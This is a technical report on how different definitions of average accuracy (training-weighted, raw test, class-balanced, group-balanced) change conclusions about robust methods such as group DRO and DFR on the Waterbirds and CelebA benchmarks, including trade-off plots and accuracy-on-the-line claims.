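The comparison covers three cases: group labels exist for both the training and validation sets, for the validation set only, or for neither. If the training set has no group labels, methods that need groups use the classes instead. Settings are usually picked by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, or by the accuracy of the worse class if that set has no group labels.

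On the project's website, Yang and colleagues also list an "oracle" criterion, which picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. No one could use it in practice, because it requires the test labels. In the paper, they use it to measure how much worst-group accuracy is lost under the realistic criteria.

The benchmark covers many measures besides worst-group accuracy, and three of them are averages of the kind discussed here:

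| Name in SubpopBench | Definition | Name used here |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Accuracy over all test samples | Raw test average |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracies on each class | Class-balanced average |
| Adjusted accuracy | Accuracy on a group-balanced dataset | Group-balanced average |

None of them is training-weighted. Yang and colleagues trained every method themselves, so they didn't have to match results copied from earlier papers, and they needed definitions that worked for all 12 datasets. But their Waterbirds averages are not comparable with those in papers that follow the original rule. Standard training averages 84.1% in SubpopBench and 97.3% in the first experiment of Sagawa and colleagues. The networks and settings also differ, but the definition probably accounts for most of the 13-point gap, since the two definitions gave averages 10.9 points apart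 for the invented model in the previous section.

In their discussion of possible harms, Yang and colleagues warn that robustness to changes in the group mix lowers overall accuracy on the training distribution. SubpopBench doesn't measure this drop on Waterbirds, because the training-weighted average is the one average it omits. On CelebA, the raw test average closely approximates the drop.

In the paper's main results table, "Avg" has yet another meaning, the mean of a method's worst-group accuracies over the 12 datasets. This mean is 59.9% for standard training and 66.2% for DFR. Neither figure measures average accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA.

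### Two meanings of "adjusted accuracy"

The word "adjusted" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. In SubpopBench, it means that every group counts equally. The Waterbirds evaluator in WILDS, a widely used collection of datasets and evaluation code, uses "adjusted" for the training-weighted average, which weights the four group accuracies by their training counts (3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057).

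Both usages make sense in context. The WILDS code weights the test accuracies towards the skewed training mix because the test set is more balanced than the training set. Yang and colleagues weight the same accuracies in the opposite direction, towards equal groups, to adjust for the remaining imbalance between groups.

For the invented model of the previous section, "adjusted accuracy" would be 96.9% in one usage and 84.8% in the other, so a paper that reports an adjusted accuracy on Waterbirds without a formula is more ambiguous than one that reports plain accuracy. The ceiling on the group-balanced average can again help rule out one usage. If a paper reports 97% adjusted accuracy and 70% worst-group accuracy, the 97% cannot be a group-balanced average, because that could not exceed 92.5%.

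### Models that did not learn from the training set

The training-weighted average takes its weights from the benchmark's training set, even when the model learned from different data. Standard training uses that set unchanged, but other methods can use quite different data. DFR fits its last layer to group-balanced data, and Vysogorets and colleagues train on a reduced set with a different mix of groups from the original. Calling their training-weighted averages "in-distribution" accuracy is therefore somewhat misleading.

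Zero-shot models such as CLIP are the extreme case. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions by training on 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI collected. To classify a bird, it compares the photograph with a short description of each class and picks the closer match. It needs no Waterbirds training images, so the 73% share of landbirds on land in that training set doesn't describe the data it learned from.

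This applies only to CLIP used in that way. Yang and colleagues also tested CLIP, but they kept only the part that processes images and trained it further on Waterbirds. OpenAI's version had a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% after standard training. A network trained this way can learn the spurious correlation in the training set, like any other network trained on Waterbirds.

The training-weighted average can still be computed for a zero-shot model, but there is no longer a special reason to use it, because the Waterbirds training mix is no closer to the model's training data than an even split would be.

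A model that never saw the Waterbirds training set may also make a different pattern of errors, because it cannot have learned the correlation from that set, although its own training data may have taught it a similar one. Suppose that a zero-shot model correctly classifies 95% of landbirds and 60% of waterbirds, whatever the background. Its training-weighted average is 86.9% and its raw test average is 87.2%. These are nearly the same because landbirds make up 77% of the training images and 78% of the test images. The group-balanced average is more than nine points lower, at 77.5%, because it gives the two bird types equal weight.

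## Do robust methods lower average accuracy or raise it?

Methods like group DRO and DFR improve accuracy on the groups where standard training does poorly, and usually reduce it somewhat on the groups where standard training does well. On Waterbirds, these changes typically lower the training-weighted average by a few points and raise the raw test average by more. Two papers can therefore test similar methods and report opposite effects on average accuracy.

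### The sign rule

Suppose a method costs the majority groups (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) *d* points of accuracy and gains the minority groups *e* points. If the minority groups have a total weight of *p* in the average, the average changes by

$$\Delta A = p\,e - (1-p)\,d$$

For a positive *d*, the average therefore rises only if

$$\frac{e}{d} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The ratio *e*/*d* is the number of points the minority groups gain for each point the majority groups lose. The right-hand side is the lowest ratio at which average accuracy does not fall.

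| Average on Waterbirds | Weight of the minority groups | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training-weighted | 5% | 19 |
| Raw test | 50% | 1 |
| Group-balanced | 50% | 1 |

If a method gains 10 points on the minority groups for every point it loses on the majority groups, then each point lost lowers the training-weighted average by about 0.45 points and raises the raw test average by 4.5. The two averages move in opposite directions whenever the minority groups gain between 1 and 19 points for each point the majority groups lose. Such a method therefore appears to lower average accuracy in a paper that uses the first average and to raise it in a paper that uses the second.

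Accuracy rarely changes by the same amount in both majority groups, or in both minority groups, so *d* and *e* are weighted means. Landbirds make up 77% or 78% of the majority images and of the minority images in both the training set and the test set, so each mean is almost the same under training weights and raw test weights. Each can differ more under the group-balanced average, which counts landbirds and waterbirds equally.

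The formula also shows how much the two averages disagree. Raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 0.45(*d* + *e*) to the change in the average, where *d* + *e* is the amount by which the method narrows the gap between the majority and minority groups. If a method narrows that gap by 20 points, the change in its raw test average will be 9 points higher than the change in its training-weighted average.

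### A second invented model

The invented Waterbirds model from earlier behaves like a network after standard training. Here it is next to a second invented model, which behaves like a network after robust training.

| | First model | Second model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99 | 94 | −5 |
| Landbirds on water | 75 | 91 | +16 |
| Waterbirds on land | 70 | 91 | +21 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 93 | −2 |
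| Worst-group accuracy | 70 | 91 | +21 |
| Training-weighted average | 96.86 | 93.63 | −3.23 |
| Raw test average | 86.00 | 92.39 | +6.39 |
| Group-balanced average | 84.75 | 92.25 | +7.50 |

The second model is about 4.3 points less accurate than the first on the majority groups and about 17 points more accurate on the minority groups, a gain of about 4 points for each point lost. That ratio is well above 1, the break-even point on the test set, and well below 19, the break-even point on the training mix. The second model therefore makes 370 fewer mistakes than the first on the 5,794 test images, but it would make about 187 more on 5,794 new images with the training mix.

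### The published results on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues report the training-weighted average, and Yang and colleagues report the raw test average in SubpopBench. The table gives each average with the worst-group accuracy in brackets.

| Results | Average | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Training-weighted | 97.0% (63.7%) | 93.5% (91.4%) | Not tested |
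| Yang and colleagues | Raw test | 84.1% (69.1%) | 88.8% (78.6%) | 92.3% (91.0%) |

Group DRO lowers the average by 3.5 points in the first row and raises it by 4.7 points in the second. Neither change is likely to be sampling error. The standard errors in the first row are 0.2 and 0.3 points. In the second row, the standard deviations over three training runs are 1.7 and 1.8 points for the first two averages and 0.2 points for DFR.

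Both conventions are still in use. In 2025, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* reprinted the 93.5% and 91.4% in a table that labels the average "Mean". *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also weights its average by the group sizes in the training data.

The rows of the table also differ in how the models were trained and selected. Both papers start from a pretrained ResNet-50, but Sagawa and colleagues searched over a grid of penalties and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. They also tuned an adjustment that gives small groups more weight in group DRO. Yang and colleagues drew settings at random and, for these results, selected models with their oracle criterion, which uses the test set. Their version of group DRO has a worst-group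 accuracy nearly 13 points lower than that of Sagawa and colleagues.

Some of the rise from standard training to group DRO may also come from an unusually weak baseline in SubpopBench. All 18 other methods in that table have a higher raw test average than standard training. One of them, focal loss, was designed for imbalanced classes and gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. Its worst-group accuracy is only 2.5 points higher than standard training's, but its raw average is 5.2 points higher.

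### Both averages for the same networks

The way to remove these differences is to compute both averages for the same networks. Yang and colleagues don't print the four group accuracies, but their other figures narrow them down. Let *L* be the accuracy on landbirds and *W* the accuracy on waterbirds. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images, so

$$A_{\text{raw}} = 0.778\,L + 0.222\,W, \qquad A_{\text{class}} = \frac{L + W}{2}$$

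For standard training, the two averages are 84.1% and 83.1%, which gives *L* = 84.9% and *W* = 81.3%. For DFR, they are 92.3% and 92.1%, which gives *L* = 92.5% and *W* = 91.7%. These solved accuracies can be checked against the published precision, the share of images the network labels "waterbird" that really show one. They imply a precision of 60.5% for standard training and 77.6% for DFR, and the published figures are 60.7% and 77.5%.

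Each class accuracy is the mean of two group accuracies. Splitting it requires two assumptions about standard training:

1. Waterbirds on land are the worst group. Their accuracy is then 69.1%, so the accuracy on waterbirds on water must be 93.5%.
2. The network gets at least 95% of landbirds on land right. Its accuracy on landbirds on water is then between 69.8% and 74.8%.

Under these assumptions, the training-weighted average for standard training is between 93.6% and 97.0%.

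DFR's worst-group accuracy of 91.0% is high enough to give a narrow range for its average without such assumptions. Accuracy must be between 91.0% and 93.9% for landbirds on land, and between 91.0% and 92.5% for waterbirds on water. The training-weighted average is then between 91.1% and 93.5%. If waterbirds on land are again the worst group, the lower bound rises to 91.4%.

DFR raises the raw test average by 8.2 points and, if the assumptions hold, lowers the training-weighted average. The size of that drop is uncertain. The two ranges are only 0.1 points apart at their closest, and rounding in the published figures could close that gap. The second assumption matters most, since each extra point of accuracy on landbirds on land adds about 0.7 points to the baseline's training-weighted average.

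Liu and colleagues report all four group accuracies for a network with standard training, and their results fit both assumptions. The network's accuracy is 72.6% on waterbirds on land, its worst group, and 99.3% on landbirds on land. If the SubpopBench baseline also reached 99.3% on landbirds on land, its training-weighted average would be 96.6%, and DFR would lower that average by at least 3 points.

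The same reconstruction can only place group DRO's training-weighted average in SubpopBench between 79.6% and 98.0%, because the other groups' accuracies could still vary widely given a worst-group accuracy of 78.6%.

### The sign reverses within one paper

The four accuracies in Liu and colleagues also allow a comparison without assumptions about the baseline. Their training-weighted average is 97.3%, the average the paper reports, and their raw test average is 85.9%.

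The paper introduces JTT (Just Train Twice) and reports an average accuracy of 93.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for it. The paper doesn't break these down by group, but they imply a raw test average of at least 90.1%. This minimum comes from starting every group at 86.7% and first raising the groups that add the most to the training-weighted average for each point they add to the raw one. Waterbirds on water are raised first, then landbirds on land, until the training-weighted average reaches 93.3%.

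JTT therefore lowers the training-weighted average by 4.0 points and raises the raw test average by at least 4.2. This assumes only that the paper computed JTT's average the same way as the baseline's. If the 93.3% were a raw test average instead, the raw gain would be 7.4 points.

The same reasoning applies to the results of Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO's training-weighted average of 93.5% and worst-group accuracy of 91.4% imply a raw test average of at least 92.5%. Their model with standard training could match that only if it correctly classified about 94% of landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues' network correctly classified 73.3% of that group, and the same accuracy here would keep the raw average of standard training below 85%. Group DRO therefore almost certainly raised the raw test average in this experiment, although the experiment is best known for showing that group DRO lowers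 the average.

### The same models on CelebA

On CelebA, the training-weighted and raw test averages are nearly equal, so the two papers should agree on whether Group DRO raises or lowers the average. Both report a drop, from 94.9% to 92.9% in Sagawa and colleagues and from 95.1% to 91.4% in Yang and colleagues.

On CelebA, the raw, class-balanced and group-balanced averages disagree. SubpopBench reports all three for the same trained networks, so differences in training and tuning cannot explain the disagreement.

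| CelebA, SubpopBench | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test average | 95.1% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Class-balanced average | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| Group-balanced average | 86.9% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 89.0% | 90.4% |

When group DRO replaces standard training, average accuracy falls by 3.7 points, stays level or rises by 5.7 points, depending on how the average is defined. The class accuracies explain the first two results. Solving for them as on Waterbirds shows that accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.7% on dark-haired people and rose by nearly as much on blonds, from 91.1% to 95.9%.

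The sign rule also works for classes, with blonds in place of the minority groups. Blonds have half the weight in the class-balanced average, so the break-even rate is 1 and the average barely moves. They make up 13.3% of the test images, so the break-even rate for the raw test average is 6.5. Group DRO correctly classifies about 128 more images of blonds but misclassifies about 867 more images of dark-haired people, a net loss of about 739 correct answers out of 19,962.

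The group-balanced average rises mainly because of blond men. If they are the worst group under standard training, as they were for Liu and colleagues, their accuracy goes up by at least 26.4 points. A gain of 26.4 points adds 6.6 points to the group-balanced average, 0.9 to the class-balanced average and 0.2 to the raw test average.

### A proposed cause of the lost accuracy

In *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, Shen and Zhao (2025) argue that robust methods have a lower average accuracy than standard training because the objective they optimize doesn't match the composition of the test set. To correct this, they use importance weights during training, with the training set as the source and the test set as the target.

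The test distribution is unknown during training, so the training weights are based on assumptions about it, including that each class has the same share of the test set as of the training set and that the misleading attribute is evenly distributed within each class. Both assumptions hold almost exactly for Waterbirds, so training with these weights on Waterbirds means training for a high raw test average.

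The main text of the paper doesn't define the average it reports. It is presumably the raw test average, because the theory is about performance on the test set and Shen and Zhao retrained SubpopBench's methods on its datasets. Their results for standard training on Waterbirds also make the training-weighted average very unlikely. They report an average of 88.25% and a worst-group accuracy of 67.76%. If that average were training-weighted, accuracy on the majority groups could be at most 89.3%, whereas the network of Liu and colleagues reached 98.6% on those groups.

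If average accuracy means the raw average, robust methods hardly lower it on Waterbirds. With group labels available, seven of the eight existing methods have a higher average than standard training. Group DRO reaches 92.03%, and a simple reweighting method reaches 93.86%. Only focal loss is lower, by half a percentage point. Shen and Zhao's own method has the highest average, 94.01%, only slightly above reweighting. They selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, which should favour a high average.

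In their results, average accuracy drops mostly on other datasets. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, group DRO lowers the average from 87.59% to 86.78%, and resampling lowers it to 84.59%. They did not test CelebA, where the raw test average falls clearly. CelebA also breaks their assumption of an even split, since men make up only 7% of the blonds in the test set.

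The mismatch explanation is sound but incomplete, and it accounts for both the drops and the gains in average accuracy on Waterbirds. Standard training optimizes for the training mix, so it has an advantage when a paper averages over that mix, while methods that give the minority groups more weight have an advantage when a paper averages over the test mix. Shen and Zhao discuss the choice of objective for a fixed test distribution, but they don't consider that papers on the same benchmark average over different distributions. That difference alone can create or remove a drop without any change to the model.

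### The loss on the majority groups

The weights determine how much a drop in accuracy on the majority groups lowers the average, but they don't change the drop itself. For example, the baseline of Liu and colleagues had 98.6% accuracy on the majority groups, weighted by their shares of the training set. Given JTT's average and worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on those groups can be at most 93.6%. JTT's error rate on birds that appear on their usual background is therefore at least 5 percentage points higher than the baseline's, however the average is defined.

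Group DRO has a similar drawback on CelebA. According to Yang and colleagues, 61.5% of the people it labels blond are actually blond, compared with 76.4% for standard training. Anyone who used the classifier to collect photographs of blond people would therefore get many more wrong ones. The class-balanced average stays level despite this, because it weights the improvement on a small class as heavily as the decline on a large one.

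An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues shows how the loss can arise. Their adjustment for small groups adds a term to each group's loss before group DRO picks the worst group:

$$\text{adjusted loss of group } g = \text{training loss of group } g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{m_g}}$$

Here *m*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training images in the group, and *C* is a constant that the researchers tune. The extra term is largest for the smallest groups, so training concentrates on them even after their training loss is low. The researchers add this term because accuracy drops more from training to test images in small groups than in large ones.

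On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the training-weighted average from 96.6% to 93.7%. The minority groups have only 5% of the weight, so most of that drop must come from the majority groups, which lost at least 2.5 points. The four groups had about equal accuracy at *C* = 2. At *C* = 4, accuracy rose further on the small groups but fell on larger ones such as landbirds on land.

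Robust training does not always come at such a cost, even by the training-weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO without the adjustment to standard training under three fixed settings on Waterbirds:

| Setting | Change in training-weighted average | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | +0.1 | +16.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | +0.9 | +63.3 |
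| One pass through the training data | −0.6 | +79.3 |

The rise under the strong penalty is partly due to a weak baseline, since standard training averaged 95.7% there and 97.3% with ordinary settings. In a fairer comparison, against the best baseline, group DRO with the strong penalty lowers the training-weighted average by 0.7 points, from 97.3% to 96.6%, and raises worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points, from 60.0% to 84.6%. The adjustment raises worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points and lowers the average by 2.9. In these experiments, most of the lost average accuracy came with the last 5.9 of the 30.5 points gained on the worst group.

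## How does the choice change plots of worst-group against average accuracy?

Researchers often compare many classifiers in a scatter plot, with one point per trained network or method, average accuracy on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. On CelebA, the same networks can form a rising line or a falling one depending on which average is plotted, so the choice can change whether networks that are better overall also appear to be better on their worst group. This is partly arithmetic, because worst-group accuracy is itself a term in every average.

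### The "accuracy on the line" claim

The phrase comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models. They measured each model's accuracy on two test sets, one from the same distribution as its training data and one from a different distribution. For many pairs of test sets, the two accuracies rose together along a nearly straight line. For example, across 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, a straight line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on a newer one accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997).

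The pattern doesn't always hold. On slides of tumour tissue, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Waterbirds and CelebA are not among the paper's main datasets. In the nearest case, which uses satellite images, Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on later images from the worst-performing world region against accuracy on earlier images, and found an R² of 0.984 over 162 models. No image counted towards both accuracies.

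Yang and colleagues apply the phrase to worst-group and average accuracy on the same test set. They say that earlier studies found a linear correlation between the two. Their own plot of worst-group accuracy against the group-balanced average also shows a linear rise. In this plot, the images in a network's worst group determine its vertical position and also help determine its horizontal position, because they count toward the average.

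### Worst-group accuracy is part of the average

Let *a* be a network's accuracy on its worst group, *w* the weight of that group, and *b* the weighted mean accuracy of the other three groups. Then

$$A = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

If *a* rises and *b* stays the same, *A* rises too. A set of networks can therefore show a positive correlation between *a* and *A* even if worst-group accuracy has no relation to accuracy on the other groups. Suppose that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated across networks, with standard deviations σ<sub>a</sub> and σ<sub>b</sub>. The correlation between worst-group and average accuracy is then

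$$r = \frac{w\,\sigma_a}{\sqrt{w^2\sigma_a^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

Worst-group accuracy usually varies much more than accuracy on the other groups. In SubpopBench's Waterbirds results, its standard deviation across the 19 methods is about five times that of the equally weighted mean of the other three groups. With a ratio of five and waterbirds on land as the worst group, the formula gives a correlation between worst-group and average accuracy of 0.06 for the training-weighted average, 0.53 for the raw test average and 0.86 for the group-balanced average. Even the correlation of 0.86 comes entirely from the weights here, so it is not evidence that worst-group accuracy improves with general accuracy.

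Using separate test images for the two axes would stop chance errors on particular images from affecting both, but it would not solve this problem, because the network's underlying accuracy on the worst group would still be part of its average.

### The slope of the line

The weights also determine how steep the line is. If only the worst group's accuracy varies and that group has weight *w*, a one-point gain raises the average by *w* points, so the slope of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy is 1/*w*.

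Robust methods usually cost something elsewhere. Suppose that each point gained on the worst group lowers *b* by *c* points. The average then changes by *w* − (1 − *w*)*c* points, and the slope is

$$\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta A} = \frac{1}{w - (1-w)\,c}$$

The slope is negative whenever *w*/(1 − *w*) is less than *c*. The table gives the result for waterbirds on land. The last column is for the case where every other group loses 0.05 points for each point the worst group gains, so *c* is 0.05 regardless of the weights.

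| Average on Waterbirds | Weight *w* | Slope if only the worst group varies | Cost *c* at which the slope changes sign | Slope at *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-weighted | 0.012 | 86 | 0.012 | −26.5 |
| Raw test | 0.111 | 9 | 0.125 | 15.1 |
| Group-balanced | 0.250 | 4 | 0.333 | 4.7 |

A loss of 0.05 points in every other group for each point the worst group gains is small, since raising the worst group by 20 points would lower the others by only one point. Even so, the line slopes downward with the training-weighted average, while it still slopes upward with the other two averages.

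The slope is a poor measure of how much the worst group benefits from general improvement. Under the raw test average, raising *c* from 0 to 0.05 increases the slope from 9 to 15, even though the other groups lose accuracy. At *c* = 0.125 the line is vertical, because the worst group's gain and the other groups' losses cancel in the average. For larger *c*, the line slopes downwards.

The two invented Waterbirds models from earlier sections also show this reversal, with less regular changes. The line through their points has a slope of −6.5 with the training-weighted average, 3.3 with the raw test average and 2.8 with the group-balanced average. These signs follow from the rule for comparing two methods. A scatter plot extends that comparison to many methods.

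### Nineteen methods on CelebA

A table in Yang and colleagues' paper gives the worst-group accuracy and three averages for 19 methods on CelebA, with group labels available in training and validation. The correlations and slopes below are this report's own calculations from that table. The slopes come from ordinary least-squares regressions of worst-group accuracy on each average.

| Average on CelebA | Correlation, 19 methods | Correlation, 17 methods | Slope, 17 methods |
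|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test | 0.00 | −0.79 | −6.4 |
| Class-balanced | 0.76 | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| Group-balanced | 0.96 | 0.99 | 4.4 |

The 17-method columns leave out LfF and MMD, which both failed outright. LfF trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one meant to avoid the bias. Its raw test average is 81.1%, lower than the 86.7% a classifier would get by always predicting "not blond". MMD, which is meant to make the network's internal features similar across groups, has a worst-group accuracy of 24.4% and recognizes only about half of all blonds.

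Leaving out results after seeing them is always questionable, and here it changes the raw correlation from about zero to strongly negative. But the full table mixes two patterns. Methods that fail can do badly on both worst-group and average accuracy, which raises the correlation, while methods that work improve one and lower the other. The group-balanced correlation is close to 1 with or without the excluded results.

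The 17 remaining methods fall mostly into two clusters. Six, including standard training, have a worst-group accuracy between 57.8% and 64.1% and a raw average between 94.5% and 95.4%. Ten, including group DRO and DFR, have a worst-group accuracy between 82.4% and 90.4% and a raw average between 91.2% and 93.6%. The falling line mainly reflects the distance between these clusters, so it is not a precise way to predict one accuracy from the other.

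The remaining method, JTT, had a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% and an average accuracy of 90.4%. Its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.2 points over three training runs. Without JTT, the raw correlation would be −0.95.

Both lines correctly describe the same networks. As with group DRO earlier, methods with higher worst-group accuracy are less accurate on dark-haired people, which lowers the raw average, and more accurate on blond men, which raises the group-balanced average.

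A line fitted to average accuracy against worst-group accuracy gives an estimate of *c*, the loss in the other groups' mean accuracy that goes with each point gained on the worst group. If blond men are the worst group throughout, *c* was about 0.11 under raw test weights, above the 0.009 at which the slope turns negative. Under equal weights, *c* was about 0.04, well below the corresponding threshold of 0.333. The estimates differ because dark-haired people have most of the weight in the raw mean of the other groups, while blond women have a third of the weight in the equal mean.

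On Waterbirds, the same calculation over all 19 methods gives worst-group accuracy a correlation of about 0.85 with the raw test average and 0.94 with the group-balanced average. The 0.94 is only a little above the 0.86 that the earlier formula gives when worst-group accuracy is unrelated to accuracy on the other groups. SubpopBench doesn't publish enough figures to calculate the correlation with the training-weighted average.

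### What the published plots contain

Yang and colleagues sort their measures by how they correlate with worst-group accuracy. They list the group-balanced and class-balanced averages as "on the line", meaning that the correlation is consistently positive across datasets. They list worst-case precision (the lowest precision for any class) and calibration error as "on the inverse line", meaning that the correlation is consistently negative. The raw test average is in neither list, so it presumably belongs to their remaining category, measures without a consistent correlation. That would fit the calculations above, which give correlations of 0.85 on Waterbirds and −0.79 or 0.00 on CelebA.

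Their plots therefore show that worst-group accuracy rises with averages that give the worst group extra weight, which does not establish that it rises with ordinary average accuracy, the share of correct answers.

The earlier work they cite does not fully support a linear relation either. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used standard training to train 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, varying the network's architecture and how it was pretrained. They plotted worst-group accuracy against the training-weighted average and found that, on both datasets, the relation "does not appear entirely linear".

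Many of the models that Izmailov and colleagues tested on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, and among these, worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy. The same was true of the best models on CelebA, whose worst-group accuracies were between 40% and 50%. The highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 51%, from a network with an average accuracy of 95.45%. A larger network had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues still conclude that models with higher average accuracy generally do better on the worst group.

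The average includes the worst group, but this explains little of any trend in the Waterbirds plot. One of the strongest models reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, about 69 points above the cluster at 20%. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, that difference would raise the training-weighted average by only 0.8 points.

The clear linear relation reported by Izmailov and colleagues is between each model's average accuracy before retraining and its worst-group accuracy after retraining with DFR. The points lie close to a line on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The two accuracies come from different classifiers that share the same features, so the average does not include the worst-group accuracy it is plotted against. This relation supports the paper's conclusion that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy learn more useful features, but it is weaker evidence about a network's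 worst-group accuracy without retraining.

In a similar comparison in 2025, Hill and colleagues correlated worst-group accuracy after standard training with worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer, holding the amount of data and the balance of groups fixed. The correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds. The comparison doesn't use average accuracy, so the choice among the four definitions cannot affect this result.

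### Plots without the overlap

One remedy is to leave the worst group out of the horizontal axis. With equal weights, the mean of the other three groups follows from two published figures:

$$b = \frac{4A_{\text{group}} - a}{3}$$

For the 17 CelebA methods, the correlation with worst-group accuracy changes from 0.99 to −0.58, so what looked like a near-perfect positive relationship is a moderate trade-off. With LfF and MMD included, the correlation is 0.59, because those two also do badly on the other groups.

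The raw test average on CelebA needs almost no correction, because blond men are a small share of the test set. Removing them from the average changes its correlation with worst-group accuracy across the 17 methods only from −0.79 to −0.82. The negative correlation therefore comes from the methods and not from how the average weights the groups.

On Waterbirds, leaving the worst group out of the group-balanced average lowers its correlation with worst-group accuracy from 0.94 to 0.55. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the weak standard-training baseline, without which it would be about 0.45. Some may also come from the other minority group, because a network that stops relying on the background should improve on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the average still includes one of them.

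Plotting worst-group accuracy against accuracy on the majority groups avoids that problem. On Waterbirds, it shows directly how much accuracy a method loses on birds in their usual surroundings. The choice between training weights and raw test weights also makes little difference, because majority accuracy is almost the same under both. In such a plot of Liu and colleagues' results, JTT would be 14 points higher than their standard network and at least 5 points further left.

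CelebA has no equally natural majority, because only one class has a strong imbalance between men and women. Accuracy on everyone except blond men, or on dark-haired people alone, would be a reasonable horizontal axis, but the weights of the remaining groups still matter, as the −0.82 and −0.58 above show.

### Curved relations between groups

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) plotted majority against minority accuracy for six datasets, including Waterbirds. They trained 500 networks on each, varying the architecture, the length of training and other settings. The points lay close to a single curve, which the researchers call a "moon shape", though they could have spread out below the diagonal. The curve was more pronounced on Waterbirds and the other two datasets with a spurious correlation.

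They had started from plots of in-distribution accuracy against accuracy on a balanced test set. With *M* for majority accuracy and *m* for minority accuracy, the two axes were

$$A_{\text{in}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad A_{\text{out}} = 0.5M + 0.5m$$

The two axes describe different populations, but both are mixtures of *M* and *m*, so their correlation would be 0.78 even if *M* and *m* were uncorrelated and varied equally. A plot of the raw test average against the training-weighted average on Waterbirds would have the same problem. Splitting the mixtures into *M* and *m* made the curve much easier to see.

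A controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues supports the view that the spurious correlation is a cause of the curvature. They trained models to classify photographs of birds, cars, horses and planes as air or land, with vehicle or animal as the misleading attribute. They kept the training set at 10,000 images and fixed the number of images in each class and with each attribute, changing only how strongly class and attribute were linked. The relation between majority and minority accuracy curved more as the link grew stronger.

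When the data contain a spurious correlation, the relation between majority and minority accuracy can also change direction. In one range of models, minority accuracy fell steadily as majority accuracy rose, and in another the two rose together. The slope of a fitted line therefore depends on which models are plotted, and weak and strong models could give slopes of opposite sign on the same dataset, even with the overlap removed. Liang and colleagues recommend majority-against-minority plots to practitioners who select models automatically and care about subgroups.

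Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can also make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated, and that spurious features can contribute to this. A negative slope therefore doesn't by itself show that the average was badly chosen.

### Probit axes

Many of these plots use probit-scaled axes. The probit transform replaces an accuracy *p* with Φ⁻¹(*p*), the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues use it because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it can follow a straight line only over a limited range, and because their lines were substantially more precise on the transformed scale.

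The transform preserves the order of the models on each axis. It also preserves the direction of any curve through the points, but changes its steepness:

$$\frac{d\,\Phi^{-1}(a)}{d\,\Phi^{-1}(A)} = \frac{da}{dA}\cdot\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(A))}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(a))}$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, which is always positive. For a network with 95% average accuracy and 70% worst-group accuracy, the factor is about 0.30. At that point, the slope of −26.5 from the Waterbirds table becomes −7.9, and the slope of 86 becomes 25.

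Probit axes cannot fix the part-whole problem, because the average still includes worst-group accuracy. For the 17 CelebA methods, the probit transform changes the correlation between worst-group and average accuracy from −0.79 to −0.81 for the raw test average and leaves it at 0.99 for the group-balanced average. A purely arithmetic relation can also look fairly straight on these axes. For example, if the other groups stay at 95% and the worst group improves from 50% to 90%, the slope of worst-group accuracy against the group-balanced average stays between about 2.2 and 2.8.

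Probit axes do not always straighten a curved relation. Liang and colleagues found that these axes straightened it on the three datasets without a spurious correlation, but that it stayed curved on the three with one, including Waterbirds.

A theoretical model by Miller and colleagues suggests why Waterbirds might be different. They consider two classes whose images form round clouds of points, and a shift that rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. For classifiers that separate the clouds with a flat boundary, the probit-scaled accuracies then follow a nearly straight line, provided the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. That condition may fail on Waterbirds, because going from the training mix to the test mix changes how often the background matches the bird, and standard training encourages a network to use the background.

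## Does the choice change which method or checkpoint comes out ahead?

The choice of average can change which method ranks first and which checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point during training) a researcher keeps. On Waterbirds, standard training changes rank the most, coming first under the training-weighted average and near the bottom under the raw test average.

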